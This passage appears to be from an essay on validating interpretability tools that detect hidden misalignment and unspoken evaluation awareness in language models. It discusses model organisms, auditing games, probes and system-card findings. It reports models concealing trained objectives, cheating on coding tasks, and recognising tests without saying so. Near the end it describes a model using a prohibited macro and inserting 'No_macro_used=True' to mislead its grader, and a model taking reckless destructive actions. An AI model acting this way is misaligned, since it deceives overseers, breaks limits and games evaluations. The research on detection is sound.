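5. Repeat the training with a different random seed. Two copies trained on the same data will still give slightly different readings, and the gap between the hiding copy and its control has to be larger than that.

The team knows what it trained the copies on and can count the omissions, so it can test whether the instrument separates models that hide discrepancies from models that don't. The team still doesn't know whether the first copy means to deceive the auditor, because intentions have no external oracle, even in a model trained for this purpose. The label also applies to the whole model, so it can't be used to determine what happened at step 12.

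### A series of known doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, preprint, October 2026) follows most of this procedure with two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Kaplan trained copies of both on 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The share of harmful answers, which he calls the dose, ranged from 0 to 100% across the copies. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so the copy with a dose of 0% serves as the matched control.

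The training worked. At a dose of 100% and with reasoning off, Qwen gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions. The true rate is probably higher, because the language model that scored the answers recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. But Kaplan was mainly interested in dispositions unrelated to medicine. His self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. He chose self-interest because it had shifted clearly in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main experiments.

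A null test, run before looking for any change, measures how much the scores vary by chance. Each model answers every question twice under the same conditions, and the two sets of answers are compared. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as many as chance predicts. A null test can reveal that a method produces false alarms, but it can't show that the questions measure self-interest, because a method that gave every model the same score would also pass.

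Kaplan also calculated how small a change the test could detect:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. With the additional 0.84, a real change of this size will pass that threshold 80% of the time. For Qwen at a dose of 75% with reasoning on, the minimum detectable change was 3.2 points, so the standard error was about 1.1. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

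The table shows the results for Qwen. The middle columns give the percentage-point change in aligned self-interest answers compared with the 0% copy. The last column shows how far an internal reading of power-seeking moved, as a share of its movement in the 100% copy.

| Harmful share | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
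| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At the 75% dose, the change with reasoning on is too small to detect, and Kaplan's 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero. With reasoning off, the same copy gave 30.4 points fewer aligned answers, which is 71% of the full drop. The internal reading had also moved 71% of the way. But at 50%, the reading had moved 49% of the way and behaviour only 35%, and on Llama at 75%, the figures were 94% and 61%. So the reading rises with the dose, but it doesn't reliably measure how much behaviour has changed.

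Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75%, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 after 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to reduce the drop somewhat, though that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's original safety training.

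The traces looked fine while the internal reading had moved, but there is little evidence that they were covering something up. Kaplan had a language model score the traces too, and at 75% only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. He took the internal readings on the prompt, before any reasoning, so they concern what training had done to the model's direct answers and don't predict what it will say after reasoning. The reading and the trace can therefore both be accurate. The test with reasoning off settles the matter, and it doesn't depend on either of them.

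### What the control reveals

In the same study, Qwen's power-seeking reading shifted even when Kaplan trained it only on correct advice, and that shift was roughly double the extra shift that harmful answers caused. The correct-advice copy behaved no worse on the self-interest test, so anyone who compared its reading with the original model's might have raised a false alarm. We can learn about the effect of harmful content from the dose series only because every copy had the same amount of medical training.

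Even with the control, it is unclear whether the power-seeking reading measures power-seeking in particular. Kaplan used published code that builds a direction for each of seven traits and measures how far a model has moved along it, averaged over 115 prompts. All seven readings changed with the dose, and at 100% the reading for confidence had moved further than the one for power-seeking. The known doses can therefore support the claim that harmful training changed the model, but not the claim that it changed power-seeking in particular. Testing that would require model organisms with different traits, such as one trained to be overconfident but not to seek power.

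Kaplan trained the 100% copy of Qwen twice from the same data. The two copies differed by 16% of the full movement on power-seeking and by 22% on confidence, while a different choice of test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%. An error bar based only on variation between prompts is therefore far too narrow. The reading of 20% at the lowest dose in the table is barely outside the noise between training runs. This noise estimate is rough because it rests on three pairs of runs.

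### A marker for unspoken suspicion

A dose is a label for a whole model, but whether a model suspects it is being tested can vary from one prompt to the next. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues therefore trained a model to label its own answers. The model adds a section sign (§) when it recognises an evaluation, but doesn't mention the evaluation in its reasoning trace.

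Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B in two stages. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models write § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Qwen learned to do this, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. In the second stage, another language model removed those passages from the reasoning traces, and the researchers trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. In most of their experiments, a system prompt also told the finished model that it was an X100.

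How often the marker appears depends strongly on what the model is told about whether it is being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, the marker appeared in 5% of answers. Adding a statement to the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94%, while adding a statement that it was not an evaluation made the marker disappear. The second statement brought the rate below 1% on all 14 datasets where it was tested.

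But the marker seems to indicate only a narrow kind of recognition. Without any such statement, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, far more often than on the harmful requests. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen's output mentioned a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but it was no more common where the output mentioned that someone meant to evaluate the model (−0.09). In tasks where the model uses tools, the marker was rare even when the system prompt included notice of an evaluation. The invoice task also uses tools, and the suspicion in it is closer to "someone is evaluating me" than to "this is an exam question", so this organism would be a poor reference for it.

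The second stage of training also kept only benchmark prompts that had produced the marker and user conversations that hadn't, so Qwen may partly have learned to attach the marker to anything formatted like an exam. This can't be the whole explanation, because the marker vanishes when the system prompt denies that there is an evaluation, and a simple formatting habit would persist.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens's word lists, and an activation oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. They built all of these on the original Qwen, so none of the instruments had learned what the marker meant. They took activations at 11 points across the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, always before the marker. All three kinds of instrument did best at the header that opens the model's turn, just before it starts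 to reason. The table gives the AUC at that point for the best version of each instrument; an AUC of 0.5 is chance. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets target evaluation awareness.

| Prompts | Best probe | Best J-lens score | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
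| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures overstate how well the instruments perform, because each column shows the version that did best on these same labels. The BBH scores are particularly weak evidence because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.97, better than any instrument in the table. Training the model as an oracle also adds little, since the original model reached a median of 0.58 without it when Donnelly and colleagues chose its best version in the same way.

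The probes did no better deeper into the reasoning, where their scores fell to about chance on WildChat and Triggers and ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 on EvalAwareBench. Some scores rose again during the answer, but those results are tentative because the marker had already appeared in many answers, which were then dropped from the comparison.

One probe was much better at changing the model's behaviour than at reading its state. Its direction is the difference between activations on prompts that describe an evaluation and prompts that describe real use. Adding this direction raised the marker's rate on harmful requests from 5% to 41%. Subtracting it lowered that rate to 0.2% and nearly eliminated the marker on WildChat. But when Donnelly and colleagues used the same direction to predict which WildChat conversations would draw the marker, it scored 0.48. So an intervention can work as predicted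 even when the direction's ordinary level doesn't help predict what the model will do in a particular case.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness, even in what they regard as an easy setting. That conclusion is fair for ready-made methods, but a low score could mean either that the methods missed a suspicion or that the marker stood for something other than suspicion. A probe trained on this model organism's own answers, with and without the marker, could show whether the activations contained the information at all, although it might simply learn to predict the marker.

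### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

These experiments used instruments to look for something specific, but an auditor usually starts without knowing what is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps find out, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper on reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing this.

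The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, and noticing a habit such as the chocolate was not enough. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

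In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the descriptions referred to the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not what connected them. The NLA mainly helped the agent explain the habits it had found, and did not help it find significantly more.

The improvement is substantial, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, and some of the set-up relied on knowing the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where an earlier study had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned the individual habits but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from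 the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. They had good reason to, but the change favours agents with an NLA. (They calibrated the grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, and then left it unchanged for all runs.)

The describer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so the fictional paper had affected its weights too. Its answer could therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to discover the objective, but it does for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from a version of Haiku without the hidden objective would help show where the answer came from.

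When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often found the fictional paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. When it could search the data from every stage of training, it looked mainly in the later stages, which don't contain the paper, and an NLA raised its success rate. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

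### What the J-lens showed in two misaligned models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine the same hidden objective. They read the activations at the start of the reply to three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", ones that touched on a trained habit, and ones that asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words for all three kinds. Neither word appeared for any prompt when they applied the J-lens to a version trained without the objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the misaligned model.

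The second model was trained on invented documents describing specific ways to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on real coding environments. Finally, it received safety training, which only partly worked. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each of these three stages with a baseline trained with neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning. They gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten in the J-lens. When they started the reply with "I" and read the activation at that word, the baseline showed almost none of these words. The other three versions showed many, even when the user only wanted a function that checks credit card numbers.

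The words for deception were already common after the first stage, before the model had practiced cheating. They became more frequent with reinforcement learning and less frequent with safety training, which fits the idea that they track misalignment. But documents about cheating presumably contain many such words, so training on those documents could make the words appear even in a model that isn't disposed to cheat. The baseline can't rule this out because it wasn't trained on the documents. A better control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same tricks but say the model does not use them. The same doubt applies to "reward" and "bias", which appeared even when the model was multiplying two numbers and its objective was irrelevant. Training may make these words appear whatever the task, like the hidden words in secret-word models.

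Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the J-lens to screen models for misalignment introduced by training. They add that the lens might miss a sufficiently practised bad behaviour, because models can carry out automatic computations without the representations it reads. Finding no misalignment with the lens would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Do trained traits resemble natural ones?

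An instrument that detects a deliberately trained trait may be detecting an effect of how the trait was trained. A trait that researchers train in with thousands of similar examples could be represented more strongly, more constantly or in a different way than one that nobody intended. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were trained. If two ways of training the same trait can lead to different conclusions about an instrument, it is hard to be confident about how the instrument will perform on a trait that nobody intended.

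Researchers who train an organism realistically can't be sure that it learned the trait they intended. They can force the trait, as Donnelly and colleagues did with the marker, and know more about what the model learned, but its training then looks less like anything that happens in practice.

One reply is that different kinds of training may converge on the same internal change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared three independently trained misaligned model organisms. They scored 0.90 on an index of how far their activations had shifted in a shared direction, while comparable random changes to the weights scored 0.11. The paper's explanation is that training draws on a pattern the model already had, in which case accidental misalignment might draw on it too. But all three organisms were deliberately fine-tuned to be misaligned. Their agreement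 shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of training data, but it doesn't show whether accidental misalignment would look the same.

Some model organisms are also less artificial than the objection implies. Kaplan trained his models on medical advice, and their self-interest was a side effect, since nothing in that data taught them to seek resources for themselves. The model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also went on to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. These side effects probably resemble accidental misalignment more closely than a planted objective does, although somebody still chose the data that led to them.

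*How to train your model organism* proposes building better model organisms and judging them by several criteria, including how natural their activations and reasoning traces are. Checking for naturalness would expose organisms whose internals are obviously strange, but it can't establish that the trait itself takes its natural form, because a model's activations could look ordinary overall while the trait was represented along an unusual direction.

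The objection also applies more to successes than to failures. An instrument can find a planted trait and still miss a natural one, but if it misses the planted trait, it has failed on a case that was probably easier. Donnelly and colleagues interpret their result this way. Planted traits aren't always easier to detect, though. Activation oracles trained on a model with a secret word were worse at reading that word than oracles trained on other models.

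The evidence on transfer is so far indirect. Kaplan reports that the monitor behind his internal readings was built on four kinds of fine-tuning data and distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly on three others, but all of those cases were deliberate. Donnelly and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from natural cases to a trained one. They trained six of their probes on traces in which the original Qwen had spontaneously said that it recognised a test, then applied them to the organism. The probes transferred poorly, with median AUCs just before the reasoning ranging from 0.48 to 0.66, perhaps because the two kinds of recognition differ internally or because the probes had learned to detect a model that is about to mention a test.

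The same pair of models could support a more direct test. The original Qwen remarks on test questions in about a third of its MMLU traces. Researchers could calibrate an instrument on the organism's marker, apply it unchanged to the original model just before such a remark, and compare the readings with those on similar questions where no remark follows. If the instrument distinguished the two, that would show that a calibration from a trained case also works on a natural one. The result would apply only to suspicions that the model goes on to state, and the model may also have unstated suspicions about some of the comparison questions.

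## Judging a reading when no correct answer is available

In ordinary use, nobody has planted a trait in the model or recorded what it was thinking, so there is no record to compare a reading with. For example, an instrument might indicate that a model suspected it was being tested while it reconciled a real client's invoices. Investigators can still work out what else should be true if the reading is right, and look for it. They learn little from finding it if they would have found it even if the reading were wrong.

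### Making a test look more realistic

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare readings of evaluation awareness with the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. So they changed things that ought to change the belief and checked whether the readings changed too. In one of their examples, the blackmail test, an assistant facing shutdown learns about an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

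To measure how often this happens, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. If at least one did, the researchers counted the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's judgments matched theirs on 97%.

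The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the researchers took as the approximate background rate. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. But 2 flagged transcripts in 50 are compatible with a true background rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% doesn't clearly differ from real use.

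For eleven evaluations, they also had Claude rewrite the users' prompts to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate of awareness was the same or lower after the rewrite on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

A rival explanation is that the NLA responds to text that looks like a test, whatever the model believes. The rewriting changed the text too, so both explanations predict the drop. Some of the flagged descriptions sound like comments on the text, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" for a question from the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The researchers designed the grader to ignore descriptions that only mention format, and found this the hardest part of designing it. But a model can recognise an exam question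 without believing that it is being evaluated. In the model organism trained to mark its own evaluation awareness, the marker followed exam questions much more closely than remarks about being evaluated. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which also fits the rival explanation.

As a partial control for this, the researchers applied the method to real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, which can look like alignment tests. The rate was low there too, so sinister content alone doesn't seem to produce the reading. The same check for exam format would use real chats in which students paste homework questions. If the NLA's output mentioned an evaluation as often for those chats as for the benchmark, the reading would be tracking the format.

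A rate of 20% also doesn't mean that the model considers a test 20% likely, and the rate would change if the researchers sampled 10 or 500 tokens instead of 50. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in fewer transcripts' NLA descriptions than in the model's written reasoning. The descriptions didn't mention suspicion even right beside where the model had written it. In every other evaluation, the model stated its suspicion in at most 5% of transcripts, so the NLA did badly on the only one with much written suspicion to compare it with.

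### Evidence left in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language.

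This suggested that someone may have translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

This is a stronger anchor than the realism test. The faulty examples existed before anyone ran the NLA, and the search for them could have found nothing. Anyone with access to the data can read an English prompt and its Russian response and see the mismatch without trusting any instrument. In the realism test, the NLA also measures the result, so a fault in the NLA can affect both the prediction and the check.

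The anchor, a set of faulty training examples, supports a claim about where the language switching came from. It doesn't establish that the model took this user to be Russian at a particular token, since the same examples might have taught it to switch languages without representing anything about the user. A large training set also contains many kinds of error, so finding one that fits the behaviour is only moderately surprising. A more demanding test would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether it still switches languages.

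It is also unclear whether anyone needed the NLA to think of this cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. Each model had it among its first three guesses in at least six attempts. The researchers already knew the cause when they wrote the description, so their wording may have helped. The training data still confirm the hypothesis, wherever it came from, but they don't show that the NLA revealed something a reader of the transcripts would have missed.

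### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Most odd behaviours don't leave a record in the training data that can be looked up. Karvonen and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviours in responses to real users' prompts and investigates them automatically.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

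```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. It returns values from 2 to 11, because the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and then adds 2. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake. When the investigating agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

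For each behaviour, the agent runs roughly 10 to 15 such experiments, and another language model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using a fixed yes-or-no question. The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if by 15 or less. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. The labels come from running the model again, so they don't depend on whether anyone finds an explanation convincing.

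Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it was given only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could read the studied model's activations but not change them, because changing them would be close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The table shows how much each tool changed the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

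| Tool | 2 uses per claim | 5 uses | 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| NLA | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues had another model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

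The readings did affect the predictions. For the random-number function, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But other readings were misleading and cancelled out such gains. The readings usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were usually visible in the transcript anyway. The predictions depended on whether one caused the other, and the NLA's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour.

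All three kinds of tool had helped auditors in earlier work on models with deliberately trained traits. When the trained trait is a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that appears in the readings but not in the prompt. The causes CHIVE finds are usually in the prompt already, so a reading that includes them adds little. Because the two kinds of study address different questions, comparing them doesn't cleanly test whether results on trained traits carry over to natural ones, but it does give a reason not to assume that they do.

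In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author calls the test fair and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had never expected them to help most here, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. He expects more from them where experiments on the prompt are hard, such as when a model refrains from serious harm only because it recognises a test, or knowingly gives answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. To check the first case with prompts alone, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which the model could, say, kill someone.

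He may be right, but in those cases it is hard to tell whether the tools are working. Karvonen and colleagues consider the lack of benefit on simple, checkable behaviours a discouraging sign for the harder ones. But the transcript alone may already have allowed predictions about as good as any method could make. The researchers don't know how high a perfect method would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model.

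They also used the experiments as training data, teaching Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. They trained each model to predict the other's behaviour in the same way. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the training gave no evidence that a model uses information only it has when it predicts what it will do. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since run CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B to produce about 5,000 edits as data. Any instrument trained on such edits would need testing on prompts and behaviours it hadn't seen.

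### Agreement between instruments

Psychologists have long had to measure traits that they can't observe directly, such as reasoning ability. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if it really measures the construct it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what this requires:

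- On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things. A test is valid if its scores are related to other measurements in the ways the theory predicts.
- On Messick and Kane's account, the question is whether there is enough evidence to justify a particular interpretation or use of the scores.
- On Borsboom's account, the construct must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores.

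Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it doesn't require anyone to establish first that a model really has reasoning or a theory of mind. He is writing about benchmarks, but the same approach suits a reading of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. That reading should rise with evidence of a test, stay low when the model writes a story about an exam, and help predict when the model will behave differently. Each correct prediction makes the label more credible. But a wrong label can also pass if the predictions don't distinguish it from the right one. For example, a reading that tracked only test-like wording would also fall when researchers made the prompts more realistic.

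Researchers can estimate the error rates of two instruments from how often they agree, if certain assumptions hold. The method comes from medical statistics, where doctors often lack a definitive diagnosis to compare a test with. Walter and Irwig's review of such methods, *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, reports that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) showed that researchers can estimate error rates without a gold standard by giving two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations where the disease is more common in one than the other.

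Suppose 20% of people in one population have the disease and 70% in the other. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.9 (it detects 90% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 0.8 (it clears 80% of people without it). Test B has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If the tests make their errors independently, the share of people in the first population who test positive on both is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

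The first term counts people with the disease and the second counts double false alarms. The other results follow in the same way.

| Result | 20% have the disease | 70% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 16% | 51% |
| Only A positive | 18% | 18% |
| Only B positive | 8% | 8% |
| Both negative | 58% | 23% |

A researcher sees only these percentages. Each column adds up to 100%, so it contains three independent numbers, which makes six altogether. There are also six unknowns: the two disease rates and each test's sensitivity and specificity.

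To recover them, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the disease rates, and let $J$ be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is zero for a test no better than chance. Test A's share of positives rises from 34% in the first population to 69% in the second, and B's from 24% to 59%. Each rise of 0.35 must equal $(\pi_2 - \pi_1)J$ for that test. Within a population, people test positive on both more often than they would if the results were unrelated, and the excess is $\pi(1-\pi)J_A J_B$. This gives three equations:

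$$(\pi_2 - \pi_1)^2 J_A J_B = 0.35 \times 0.35 = 0.1225$$

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1) J_A J_B = 0.16 - 0.34 \times 0.24 = 0.0784$$

$$\pi_2(1-\pi_2) J_A J_B = 0.51 - 0.69 \times 0.59 = 0.1029$$

The equations have two solutions. One gives the true rates of 0.2 and 0.7, with $J = 0.7$ for both tests, and the sensitivities and specificities follow from that. The other swaps the sick and the healthy, which gives rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and makes both tests worse than chance. Assuming that each test beats chance rules out this second solution.

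Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate group of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The results from this group are an outside check on the estimates of missed cases, but not on those of false alarms.

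### When two instruments share their mistakes

A probe and an NLA could replace the two tests, with suspicion of being tested as the trait. The method then requires that, among transcripts where the model suspects nothing, a false alarm from the probe doesn't make one from the NLA more likely. The same must hold for misses among transcripts where the model is suspicious. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the probe and the NLA read the same activations, which carry information about the prompt's wording. Tidy wording and round numbers could therefore cause both to err on the same transcript.

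The earlier example shows how overlapping errors affect the estimates. Each test keeps its true error rates, but the two tests now jointly flag 8% of unaffected cases instead of 2%, and 78% of affected cases instead of 72%. The share of double positives rises to 22% in one population and 57% in the other. A researcher who assumes independence would calculate the following values.

| | True value | Estimate |
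|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Specificity of A | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Share affected, first population | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Share affected, second population | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Both instruments look more accurate than they are because the method counts their shared mistakes as correct detections. The data can't reveal this error, since six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly. In the extreme case, where both instruments respond only to test-like wording, the method would estimate how well they detect that wording, and the researcher would mistake this for how well they detect suspicion.

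The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. If the populations are benchmark prompts and real conversations, a test that reacts to wording will probably raise more false alarms on the benchmark. Adding a third test gives 14 independent numbers for 8 unknowns, so some violations would show up as a poor fit. But if all three tests respond to the wording, the method could still fit the data well.

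Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they work differently. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 use a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph traced the reply more strongly to an earlier "ends in 91" feature than to the tool's result. The graph estimates influence while the NLA only describes content, so they are less likely to share all the same errors, although both start from the same activations. One could test this explanation without either method by giving the model sums too hard to do without a tool and checking whether it then reports the tool's answer.

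### Rare traits and false alarms

As with the rare arithmetic errors in the circuit study, even an accurate instrument produces mostly false alarms when the trait is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts involve hidden suspicion, and an instrument has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It will flag 90 of the 100 suspicious transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of flags that are right is

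$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%. If half the transcripts involved suspicion, about 95% of the flags from the unchanged instrument would be right. A result from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag in real use.

Checking many tokens makes false alarms more likely. If an NLA wrongly mentions an evaluation in one description out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each will contain at least one false mention. This gives a specificity of about 95%, as in the example.

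A second instrument with the same accuracy could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. If investigators then kept only the transcripts that both instruments flagged, about 77% of those flags would be right. The figure would stay at 15% if the second instrument made exactly the same mistakes as the first.

### What system cards report

Developers already use internal readings to describe new models in system cards, the reports published with a model's release. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card also introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness, the model's awareness that it is being tested, which it doesn't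 always put into words.

The validations Anthropic has described for such readings vary. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up the language-switching reading with training data and the tool reading with an attribution graph. No comparable evidence is available for most claims about what a model knew or intended. In an August 2026 post, Karvonen and colleagues noted that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Without that comparison, it is usually impossible to tell how much the reading added.

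In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, a task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to NLA descriptions, the line was a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Someone who read only the transcript might well suspect the same motive, since it already shows the prohibition, the macro and the false statement. To find out whether the NLA added evidence about the motive, one would have to compare its descriptions with such a reader's guesses.

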